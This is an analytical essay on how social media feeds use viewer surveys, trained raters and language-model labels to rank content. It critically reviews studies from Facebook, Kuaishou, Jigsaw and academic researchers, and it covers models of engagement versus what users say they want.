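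Facebook uses the model both to rank videos and to choose the candidates for ranking. In ranking, the UTIS score is one input to the value formula, which modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one. To choose candidates, Facebook uses predicted answers to re-rank its list of each person's interests, then looks for more videos that fit the top ones. It also trains some of the models that fetch candidates to reproduce UTIS's predictions, a technique called distillation. This early use matters because the value formula can only reorder the videos it receives. If the first stage fetches only popular clips, a beekeeper won't see a video about bees, even if it would have scored well.

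In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Facebook also reports better retention but gives no figure. If the 5.4% is a relative change, as such figures usually are, high ratings would have risen from, say, 40% of answers to about 42%.

The rise in engagement is the more surprising result, since many platform staff expect higher quality to reduce clicks. It suggests that Facebook's old ranking was plainly wrong about what interested people, and that correcting such mistakes can benefit both viewers and the company, though it doesn't show that their interests will always align.

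Facebook describes UTIS's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, but the survey asked about neither satisfaction nor wellbeing. The woman who watches comedy clips at one in the morning could truthfully give every one a 5. Meta has also tested a question about whether people intend to come back for similar content. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this question predicted next-day retention better than other surveys did, but it isn't about wellbeing either.

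### Kuaishou's EASQ

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". People without an opinion can choose "Uncertain" instead of inventing one. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures they have seen enough to judge, but people can't rate most videos they swipe away immediately.

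Li and colleagues found that people who answered "Satisfied" had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and those who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged less. They take this as a sign that the survey is valid, and it does show that people weren't tapping at random. But the platform already has the behavioural data, so the survey is useful only where the two disagree.

EASQ, the system that Li and colleagues built on these answers, trains the ranking model itself on the answers as they arrive, instead of using a separate satisfaction model whose predictions staff add to a formula. This is riskier, because a few unusual answers could damage a model that serves hundreds of millions of people, and the large volume of behavioural data could erase what the model learns from the answers.

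EASQ's first safeguard is to give the answers their own weights. Part of the existing model multiplies the features of a viewer and a video, x, by a large matrix W to give a representation h = Wx. EASQ adds a second term, BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), comes from language models. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so together they hold only 16,000 weights, which a small number of answers can train far more reliably than a million.

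Two branches then take the sum of both terms as input. The main branch learns to rank videos by behaviour, and the satisfaction branch learns to rank them by survey answers. The main branch's errors update only W, and the satisfaction branch's errors update only A and B. The main branch can therefore use what the model has learned from the surveys without overwriting it.

The second safeguard governs how survey preferences reach the main branch, whose score alone decides the order that people see. Li and colleagues adapt direct preference optimization, or DPO, which engineers developed to train language models on people's choices between two answers. The loss for one pair of videos is

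loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(x⁺) ÷ π_ref(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻) ÷ π_ref(x⁻)) ] )

and its parts are as follows:

- x⁺ is the video with the better survey answer and x⁻ the one with the worse answer.
- π is the main branch's score for a video, and π_ref is the score from a reference model. In EASQ the reference is the satisfaction branch.
- The first logarithm measures how much higher the main branch scores the better video than the reference does. It is zero if the scores are equal and negative if the main branch scores it lower.
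- The second logarithm does the same for the worse video. Subtracting it rewards the main branch for raising the better video and lowering the worse one.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Kuaishou uses 0.1.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and −log turns that into a penalty, which shrinks as the bracket grows.

Suppose a viewer was satisfied with video A and dissatisfied with video B. The main branch scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, and the reference scores them at 0.5 and 0.4. The bracketed term is log(0.3 ÷ 0.5) − log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = −0.92, and the loss is 0.740. If training moves the main branch's scores to 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the bracketed term is zero and the loss falls to 0.693. If it moves them to 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the loss falls to 0.670.

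The formula follows from the older method it replaces, which trains a reward model on people's choices, then trains the main model to maximize reward minus a penalty of β times its distance from the reference. Solving that problem on paper shows that a given model is the best possible one when the reward for each video is β × log(π ÷ π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the viewer. That term cancels when one compares two videos for the same viewer, leaving the expression inside σ. Engineers can therefore train on the choices directly, without first building a reward model.

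That derivation assumes a fixed reference, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. Kuaishou's engineers instead let their reference keep learning from new answers, because tastes change and a frozen copy soon goes out of date. They still describe it as a source of stability, but it works differently from a frozen copy. It already tends to score the satisfying video higher, which gives the main branch a target. The loss keeps pushing the main branch in the same direction after it passes that target, and with β at 0.1 the push is almost as strong as before. Most of the restraint must therefore come from the behavioural training that runs alongside and from the weight on the DPO loss. Li and colleagues found that raising this weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

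They first tested EASQ on past survey answers from two settings on the platform. One baseline was a version of Kuaishou's ranking model trained on the same answers in the ordinary way, without separate weights or DPO. It put a video the viewer was satisfied with in first place 43.8% of the time in one setting and 47.0% in the other, compared with 47.7% and 51.1% for EASQ. Zhang and colleagues' method, rebuilt on the same base, scored 46.9% and 48.1%. Removing any one part of EASQ made the results worse. Removing LoRA worsened them most, which supports the idea that the answers need their own weights.

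Live tests followed on 5.1% of traffic for seven days, against the model then in use:

| Change with EASQ | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Forwarding a video | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Every measure improved in both settings, and Kuaishou has since deployed the system. But the gains in satisfaction were small, despite a great deal of engineering aimed at it. If 60 of every 100 answers had been "Satisfied", the larger gain would have raised that to about 60.5. Seven days is also a short test. As with YouTube's "trashy" videos, early results could understate the benefits of a better feed as easily as overstate them.

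A follow-up from Kuaishou shows how much the survey answers changed the ranking. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each model's ranking matched the platform's separate predictions of clicks, watch time and other actions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For clicks, the match was 0.706 with the model trained only on behaviour and 0.672 with EASQ. For watch time it fell from 0.667 to 0.598, though for comments it rose slightly. Yet people watched more with EASQ in the live tests. The two results come from different experiments, but together they suggest that sorting videos by predicted viewing doesn't always produce the most viewing.

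Shao and colleagues improved on EASQ without collecting any new kind of survey data. Their method estimates how uncertain the model is about each video and gives more weight in training to pairs of videos with high uncertainty. These are mostly videos on which the behavioural predictions conflict, such as one that people tend to finish but seldom like. With this change, the share of cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48.5% to 53.1%, a larger gain than EASQ had made over ordinary training on the answers. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the orders implied by behaviour and by the survey. A platform that can show only a few surveys could therefore show more of them on videos where its predictions disagree, as long as it then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

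## The case for training on raters' judgements of content

Viewers can't rate the effects of a post that they don't see, and some effects fall on people who are never surveyed. Supporters of rater labels therefore argue that platforms should also train on the judgements of people or language models given time to examine a post and a rubric to apply.

### What viewers cannot report

Suppose a man with high blood pressure watches a video that recommends a herbal supplement, and says in a survey that the video was clear and useful. If the supplement interferes with his medicine, he can't learn that from the video. Better survey wording wouldn't help, because he answered honestly without knowing about the interaction. A rater who checks medical guidance might catch the problem.

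Posts can also affect people other than the viewer. A clip that mocks a disabled teenager may amuse almost everyone who watches it, so it would score well even in a perfect survey of viewers. A rater can take the teenager into account, though the result isn't strictly a wellbeing rating, because a wellbeing rating concerns the person who sees the post. Most systems that use rater labels measure other things, such as emotional tone, hostility to political opponents or the quality of an argument.

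A platform that uses rater labels also does not have to wait for viewers to react. Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, describe a Facebook system that had to make predictions while a post was new and had little or no engagement. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who work at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion, make a similar case in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*. They argue for scoring the content itself because survey answers are too sparse and likes too crude to show what people value.

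A rubric also puts the platform's standard in writing. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that feeds already embody values, mostly implicit ones such as time spent, and that researchers should make them explicit and adjustable. Their argument partly answers the engineers who call judging quality paternalistic, but it doesn't settle who should write the rubric.

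### The comparison with search engines

In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Chen recalls the effects of engagement targets at three companies where he worked. At YouTube they led to needlessly long videos, and at Twitter to toxic posts at the top of the feed. At Facebook they made Hooters the top result when people searched for restaurants in Houston. Chen later founded Surge AI, which sells human labelling, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes.

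His full article on the Surge AI blog compares feeds with search engines. When someone searches for Barack Obama's date of birth, the best results page gives the date at the top, so they have no reason to click on anything. A search engine that maximised clicks would leave the date out. Google and Bing therefore pay trained raters to score how relevant each result is to the query, and treat the score as a core measure of quality.

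Chen proposes that Facebook do the same with a principle such as helping people feel closer to friends and family. To choose between two ranking algorithms, Facebook would show 1,000 raters the top five posts from each and ask how close each post made them feel, from 1 to 5. A 5 means the post makes the rater want to phone the friend who posted it, and a 1 means it makes the rater want to unfriend them. Facebook could launch the algorithm with the higher score and also train its ranking models on the scores.

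Chen often prefers trained raters to users for judging content. Users ignore surveys, those who answer are unusual, and none of them will study 50 pages of guidelines on questions such as whether a pet counts as family. Chen says he has often worked on recommendation systems where satisfaction in user surveys went up after staff deliberately made the recommendations worse.

He likens the choice to a trade-off between bias and variance. If n people rate a post, the typical error of their average is

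√(bias² + SD² ÷ n)

Suppose viewers' answers on a five-point scale have an SD of 1.2 and no bias. Suppose also that trained raters agree more closely, with an SD of 0.6, but on average score posts 0.3 points higher than viewers would.

| Ratings per post | Typical error, viewers | Typical error, trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

With five ratings per post, trained raters' scores match what viewers think more closely than viewers' survey answers do, but with fifty the survey answers are closer. Few posts ever collect fifty survey answers, which favours raters. Chen counts uneven response to surveys as variance, but it is a bias, because collecting more answers from the same kinds of people doesn't remove it. This strengthens his case for raters, because a platform can choose who they are.

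The comparison with search fails because a rater can check a search result against the person's query, whereas someone who opens Instagram hasn't asked for anything in particular. The effect of a post on that person also depends on facts about their life that the post doesn't contain.

In his demonstration, Chen asked 100 raters to score posts in their own Facebook feeds. The posts averaged 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. One rater called a friend's dark joke "horrible", explaining that a stroke had left the rater in a wheelchair. Another gave the top score to a photograph of a woman with breast cancer, a friend since childhood, because it showed how strong she was. A stranger could not have given either rating from the post alone, however long the guidelines. The raters were paid, but they were judging posts as viewers of their own feeds, so their ratings show little about how well outside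 raters would do.

### Choosing what to judge

Most rater systems follow the same steps. Staff choose a quality to measure, called a construct, and write a rubric for it. Raters label a sample of posts, and staff measure how closely the raters agree. Staff then train a classifier on the labels or prompt a language model with the rubric. They compare the resulting scores with labels they had set aside for testing, and add the scores to the ranking.

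Anyone writing a wellbeing rubric first needs to decide whose wellbeing it describes. Often it is that of the post's author. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring posts on a wellbeing scale where 10 means the author has no symptoms and functions very well, 7 means mild symptoms such as a depressed mood and some insomnia, and 5 means suicidal thoughts. Such a scale may help to find people who need support, but a feed that favoured high scores would bury their posts, whether or not the posts harmed readers.

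Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compared the feelings that people had attached to their own posts, such as "feeling excited", with raters' judgements of how a reader would feel. The correlation was 0.5 for sadness but only 0.12 for excitement and 0.11 for gratitude, so the mood of a post's author is a poor guide to the reader's.

Facebook needed raters because the same reaction can mean opposite things. Someone who taps the "sad" face may be comforting a friend, or may never want to see such a post again. The engineers listed 15 responses, including inspired, informed, relaxed, scared and neutral. They split anger in two, which let raters distinguish a report on polluted drinking water from a string of insults. People are "constructively angered" by a post that is infuriating but informative or socially useful, and "destructively angered" by one that is unproductive or unhealthy.

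The annotators answered the question "How might someone feel after seeing the following post?" and could choose up to three responses. Facebook considered asking how the post made the annotators themselves feel, which would have suited a personalised feed better. But the annotators weren't the users who would see the posts, and five people per post were too few to represent everyone's reactions. The labels are therefore guesses about how a typical reader would feel. A post can also cause strong feelings without being good or bad for anyone.

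Jia and colleagues built a rubric for Facebook posts from eight anti-democratic attitudes that a large earlier political science study had measured with surveys. The attitudes include dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. The researchers scored each post from 1 to 3 on how far it would promote each attitude in its audience, then added the eight scores to get a total between 8 and 24.

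Political scientists had tested the survey as a measure of what people think, but that doesn't establish that the rubric measures how a post affects them. At least part of the total score also measures heated language, which is easier to recognise than a threat to democracy. For "support for undemocratic practices", a post scores 2 if it expresses no such support but contains partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration. It scores 3 if it combines such support with name-calling and emotion. A calm post urging a party to ignore an election result fits none of the three levels.

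### How far raters agree

Once the rubric exists, several people apply it to the same posts. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. It can differ greatly from the plain percentage of agreement. Suppose two raters each say whether a quality is present in 100 posts:

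| | Both say "present" | Both say "absent" | They disagree | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common quality | 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Rare quality | 0 | 96 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

In the second row, the raters never agreed that a post had the quality. They agreed 96% of the time only because almost no post had it.

Jigsaw found low agreement between raters when it built a set of comments labelled for "bridging", which means helping people to talk across political divides. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team began with more than 20 concepts and ran two pilots, each with 40 online crowd workers. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers had rewritten the definitions.

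They then hired raters in the United States through a staffing agency and trained them in three sessions of 90 minutes. The raters tried out the definitions, argued about examples and helped to revise the wording. After that they met a researcher every week to discuss difficult cases. Seven raters labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for six qualities. Curiosity, for example, means trying to clarify something or asking questions in order to understand a person or topic better. The researchers compared the results with an older set of similar size, which crowd workers had labelled from a template without any discussion:

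| Quality | Alpha, crowd workers | Alpha, trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | no data | 0.489 |

The gains are large, but even for curiosity, the trained raters still disagreed 37.5% as much as they would have by chance. Raters who meet every week may also learn to agree with each other without getting better at recognising curiosity. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures agreement, not quality.

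Raters also had little time to apply the "considered standard" that supporters hope for. The researchers required at least 30 comments an hour, and some raters managed 60, which left one or two minutes per comment to judge six qualities. They saw each comment without the ones before and after it. Several found Canadian politics hard to follow, and one said that very far-right politics made it hard to stay unbiased.

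In Jia and colleagues' study, alpha was much higher, at 0.895 across 405 posts. But the two raters were members of the research team who had developed the rubric, so people outside the team might apply it less consistently. Facebook's annotation was far larger, with 348 people labelling nearly 820,000 posts and five annotators per post. Each annotator's ratings correlated with the mean of the others' at 0.52 on average. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compare this with 0.28 in earlier work on authors' emotions, but that work used 28 categories and three raters, which made agreement harder.

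If raters differ because tastes differ, more discussion won't help much, but averaging will. Pinterest built its image-quality model on ten survey responses per image. If any two people's answers have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average of k answers is

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two people's answers about the same image have a correlation of only 0.2, the average of ten answers has a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.71. The ten people may be ordinary users, but their average describes the image, so it works like a rater label. Pinterest uses such signals more widely. According to MediaPost, the company's *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals* draws on in-app surveys and independent assessments of content quality, and warns that relying on them too heavily can also make the experience worse.

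### From labels to a model

Jigsaw trained its classifiers on thousands of comments, each rated by 3 to 10 crowd raters. Saltz and colleagues report that each comment's label was the share of raters who saw the quality being rated, so a comment that six out of ten raters called constructive was labelled 0.6. These labels preserve disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

On held-out comments, the AUC was 0.957 for personal stories, 0.873 for curiosity and 0.857 for constructiveness. Personal stories are the easiest to recognise because the writer describes something that happened. Jigsaw had also explored compassion, nuance and respect, but chose the first three for its study because their classifiers had the highest AUC at the time. That was a sensible engineering choice, but it favours qualities that a model can detect over those that matter most to readers. Whether a post is good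 for someone is among the hardest qualities to detect.

Saltz and colleagues then showed 460 American news readers mock-ups of the comment sections under two *New York Times* articles. Each reader saw the top ten comments, ranked by one of the three qualities or in the newspaper's own order. Under a political opinion piece, readers rated the comments' informativeness at 2.13 out of 4 in the newspaper's order, 2.65 when ranked by curiosity and 2.69 when ranked by constructiveness. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference.

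Under an article about restaurants, personal stories did make the comments more informative, as did constructiveness, but curiosity didn't, because readers wanted recommendations and got questions. A classifier can therefore detect a quality accurately under two articles even if the quality is useful under only one. The readers judged the comment section but weren't asked how it affected them.

Jia and colleagues gave their rubric to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, as a prompt instead of training a model. They refined the prompt's wording on 205 of their labelled posts and tested it on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' and an alpha of 0.78. On a scale from 8 to 24, they differed from the researchers' by 1.2 points on average.

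GPT-4's agreement with the researchers varied across the separate scores. Alpha was 0.81 for dislike of the other party, 0.32 for support for undemocratic candidates and −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 gave the same score as the researchers on 97.5% of posts for undemocratic candidates and 72.5% for undemocratic practices. But the researchers scored about 99% of posts as 1 on both, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them more often. The errors hardly affected the total, since these two scores rarely varied, but a platform that cared most about such posts couldn't have relied on GPT-4 to find them.

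Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and prompting one is now a common way to label text. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the company's comment-scoring service, Perspective API, will close after December 31, 2026, partly because better AI has reduced demand for a standalone tool.

A platform can also combine the two approaches by having a large model label a sample of posts and training a cheaper one on those labels. *A population-level assessment framework for flood-related wellbeing from public discourse in Ireland* (2026) did this with 224,000 posts. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 10,000 of them for flood-related wellbeing, and a smaller model trained on those labels scored the whole set. The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart, which is lenient. On a five-point scale, a model that gave every post a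 3 would count as right about every post labelled 2, 3 or 4. Good agreement also shows only that the small model imitates the large one, so people still have to check the large model's labels.

### Putting the scores into a feed

Jia and colleagues used their scores directly, to move posts down, remove them or cover them with a warning. They recruited 1,380 supporters of the two main American parties and showed most of them a mock feed of 60 political posts. The engagement feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares, with no personalisation. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

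| What participants saw | Animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved down | −5.0 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving the posts down reduced animosity by 0.25 SD without lowering participants' satisfaction or the time they spent on the feed. In a second experiment with 558 people, average animosity was 69.3 for the feed based on GPT-4's scores and 69.0 for the one based on the researchers' scores, against 74.8 for the engagement feed. This is the study's best evidence for rater labels, because it shows that a language model could replace the human raters without losing the effect.

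The comparison with the chronological feed is less encouraging, because putting the newest posts first reduced animosity as much as the rubric did, without judging content. Sorting by raw engagement seems to have caused the extra animosity, which both other methods avoided. The feed was also entirely political, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that political posts make up only 2% of what people see on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, so the same scores would affect fewer posts in a normal feed.

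Participants saw the warnings as a threat to free speech but did not object in the same way when the researchers moved or replaced posts. Jia and colleagues count this in favour of reranking. However, people can see a warning but usually can't tell that a post has moved, so they may object less only because they don't know about the change.

Facebook used its labels more cautiously. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues decided against giving predicted feelings their own weight in the value formula, because a feeling alone doesn't show whether a post should rank higher or lower. Instead, they trained a model to predict engagement and raters' labels of feelings, and used it to summarise each post as a list of 32 numbers. This list became an input to another model, which predicted how viewers would answer a survey about whether they wanted such posts.

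The annotators' labels described a typical reader, so the engineers also had to infer what particular people felt. They assumed that if annotators had called a post inspiring and someone liked it, that person had felt inspired. This doesn't work for unpleasant feelings, since liking a frightening post doesn't mean that it frightened you, so they left the annotators' labels for anger, sadness and fear out of training. For these feelings, which matter most in judging harm, the model could learn only from reactions and other engagement signals, whose ambiguity the annotation was supposed to resolve.

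On past survey answers, the new input closed more than 8% of the gap between the old model's AUC and a perfect score. If the old AUC had been 0.75, the new one would have been at least 0.77. In a 14-day test with more than 20 million users, views of misinformation, engagement bait and similar content fell by more than 0.6%, and likes rose by about 0.4%. The changes are small, but they came from improving one input to one of many models. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues note that they predicted responses to single posts and don't know how these combine over a session, where ten sad posts in a row may affect someone quite differently from one.

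### A rubric based on wellbeing

Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, came closest to a rubric for wellbeing itself. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, score comments from 0 to 10 on each of three perspectives:

- **Individual wellbeing.** This combines satisfaction with life and PERMA, a psychological model whose five elements are positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.
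- **Positive use of social media.** This includes honest self-expression, civil participation, feeling connected to others and self-control.
- **Character strengths.** These come from a list of 24 widely valued traits, such as kindness, curiosity, bravery and humility.

GPT-4o wrote a short justification for each score, then considered the three together and gave an overall score from 0 to 10 with an explanation. No formula set the weight of each perspective. A comment that praised someone's point and suggested more money for government auditors scored 7. A sarcastic complaint about "spam" from "the usual suspect" scored 3.

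These scores seem reasonable as judgements of how constructive the comments are, but their connection to anyone's life satisfaction is less clear. Psychologists developed the measures for people describing their own lives, and the research that Wu and Zhao cite in support shows that people's posts can predict the writers' wellbeing and character. The rubric gives no direct way to tell whether a reader is better off for seeing a comment about auditors.

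Wu and Zhao tested the scores on 496 Americans, using comments from Reddit on eight political questions. For each question they picked four comments, two with many upvotes but low rubric scores and two with high rubric scores but few upvotes. Each participant saw four of the questions and chose the comment they would most like to post. The display changed from one question to the next, so everyone saw all four versions:

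| Scores on display | Chose a comment with a high rubric score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| Rubric only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Wu and Zhao emphasise that adding rubric scores to popularity scores raised the share from 50.9% to 68.5%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points. They report the gain as 0.326, but that figure is the difference between the rubric-only and popularity-only results.

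When shown no scores (first row), people chose the better-scored comments 67.2% of the time, and the difference from 68.5% was not statistically significant. The gain from adding the rubric scores therefore only cancelled out the effect of showing popularity. On these figures, a platform could have achieved about the same result by hiding the popularity scores, without building a rubric.

The same row also provides some support for the rubric. Two of the four comments had high rubric scores, so people choosing at random would have picked a high-scoring comment half the time. People actually did so two-thirds of the time without any prompting, which suggests that GPT-4o's scores partly match what people want to say in public. They may want to read something different, since someone can enjoy a sarcastic comment without wanting to say it publicly.

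The experiment mainly tested whether showing people a number can persuade them. Participants saw the rubric score labelled "Expert Score", with no explanation of who the experts were, and the label may account for much of the effect. Wu and Zhao had no group that saw random numbers under the same label, so the results can't separate the influence of the rubric from that of the word "expert". In a ranked feed, the score would change which comments people saw, but they would not see the score itself. Finding out whether this helped them would require ranking real feeds by the score and later asking readers how they were.

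## Does engagement track what people value?

Platforms would hardly need ratings if people engaged most with the posts they valued most. Ranking by engagement increases retention, but people may keep coming back to a feed while wishing it showed them something else. Defenders of engagement and defenders of ratings disagree about how often this happens, and about whether people's clicks or their stated wishes are better evidence of what they value.

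### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay. They leave out advertising and profit to show that even a well-meaning platform can fail to do so. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

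In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without deciding to. If not, the reflective self takes over and decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as it still wants posts.
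- W is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time one post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, each post brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average. After that, the person stays only as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self, which takes another p ÷ (1 − p) posts on average. These bring no value and cost W each. The expected number of posts, T, and the expected net value of the visit, S, are therefore

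T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

S = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the person stays away.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. The platform starts with p and q both at 0.5 and then tries two changes:

| | p | q | Posts seen (T) | Value of the visit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Posts that are harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
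| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from three posts to five. One makes the person much better off and the other much worse off, but the platform can't tell which is which from the length of the visit.

As the platform raises p from the starting feed, visits get longer until p reaches 0.8. At that point the person sees six posts and gains nothing overall, so the feed with the longest visits is barely worth opening. If p rises any further, they stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

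Moreishness isn't always bad, because posts that hook people may also be better. Suppose q stays at 0.5 but v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p. The best feed for the user then has a p of about 0.29, and each visit lasts 2.4 posts and is worth 4.2. Visits are longest, at 7.7 posts, when p is about 0.85, but they are again worth nothing.

Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse (p = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In their model, a viewer watches five videos of a series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 and gets a total value of 2.5. If the videos are better, with v = 3 and q = 0.5, the viewer watches only two but gets a total value of 4.

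They also prove that if no post is very moreish and all posts have roughly equal value, the feed that maximises engagement is nearly the best one for the user. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the posts a platform has to choose from, so it may work well for science videos and badly for celebrity gossip.

The model also weakens the argument from retention. The person in the table would open a feed worth 1 as readily as a feed worth 7, because both are better than the alternative. Real people have different alternatives, so a worse feed would lose some users. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms watch for longer visits by fewer people.

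For simplicity, the model assumes that people can predict the value of a visit accurately, that posts don't depend on one another, and that users never form habits. Its most important assumption is that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person, so it gives no value to posts the person sees after the reflective self has had enough. Someone who trusts revealed preference would reply that those posts were worth something, or the person would have left. The model assumes that people are divided in this way and derives the consequences, so data are needed to show that they actually are.

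### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed, then asked participants about all of the posts in random order.

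For each post, the researchers asked people whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" it when they used Twitter. People could answer yes, no or indifferent. This meas ​ures which posts they wanted to see, not whether a post was good for them. The researchers also asked what emotions the author expressed and what the reader felt. If a post was political, they asked how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made the reader feel about each side.

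| Measure | Algorithm compared with newest posts first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
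| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm's posts made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because platforms want people to come back. They got the same pattern of results when they had GPT-4 judge the posts' politics and their authors' emotions, so it doesn't depend only on how participants read the posts. However, these results measure reactions to single posts, not subjective wellbeing.

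The last two rows are the most relevant to the dispute. The researchers scored the answers as 1, 0 or −1. If these scores had an SD of 0.8, the overall gain would be equivalent to about one post in twenty moving from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss among political posts would be equivalent to about one in seven moving down a step. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but people said they wanted the posts it chose only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political posts less.

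A defender of engagement could reply that the baseline was unusually strong. The newest posts all came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, while the algorithm also drew on other accounts. Some of the algorithm's posts may have been unwelcome because they came from strangers, not because the algorithm had predicted that they would be engaging, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

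The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Each judged about twenty posts in a row, which may have made some answers careless, although the researchers removed people who failed attention checks.

### A feed sorted by the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They took the roughly twenty posts the person had rated, sorted them by the answers, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with the algorithm's feed, this "stated preference" feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the posts and in readers' reactions to them. It was also less partisan and hostile.

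But these last two improvements came almost entirely from removing posts that readers disagreed with. The feed had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. Readers' feelings about either side also didn't differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. Ranking political posts this way might therefore give people a more pleasant feed that agrees with them more often, without improving how they feel about the other side.

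This result complicates the idea that surveys correct the biases people express through engagement. Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier Facebook research by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, time to reflect won't remove it.

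When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. The ranking still put the reader's answers first, and used hostility only to choose between posts the reader wanted equally.

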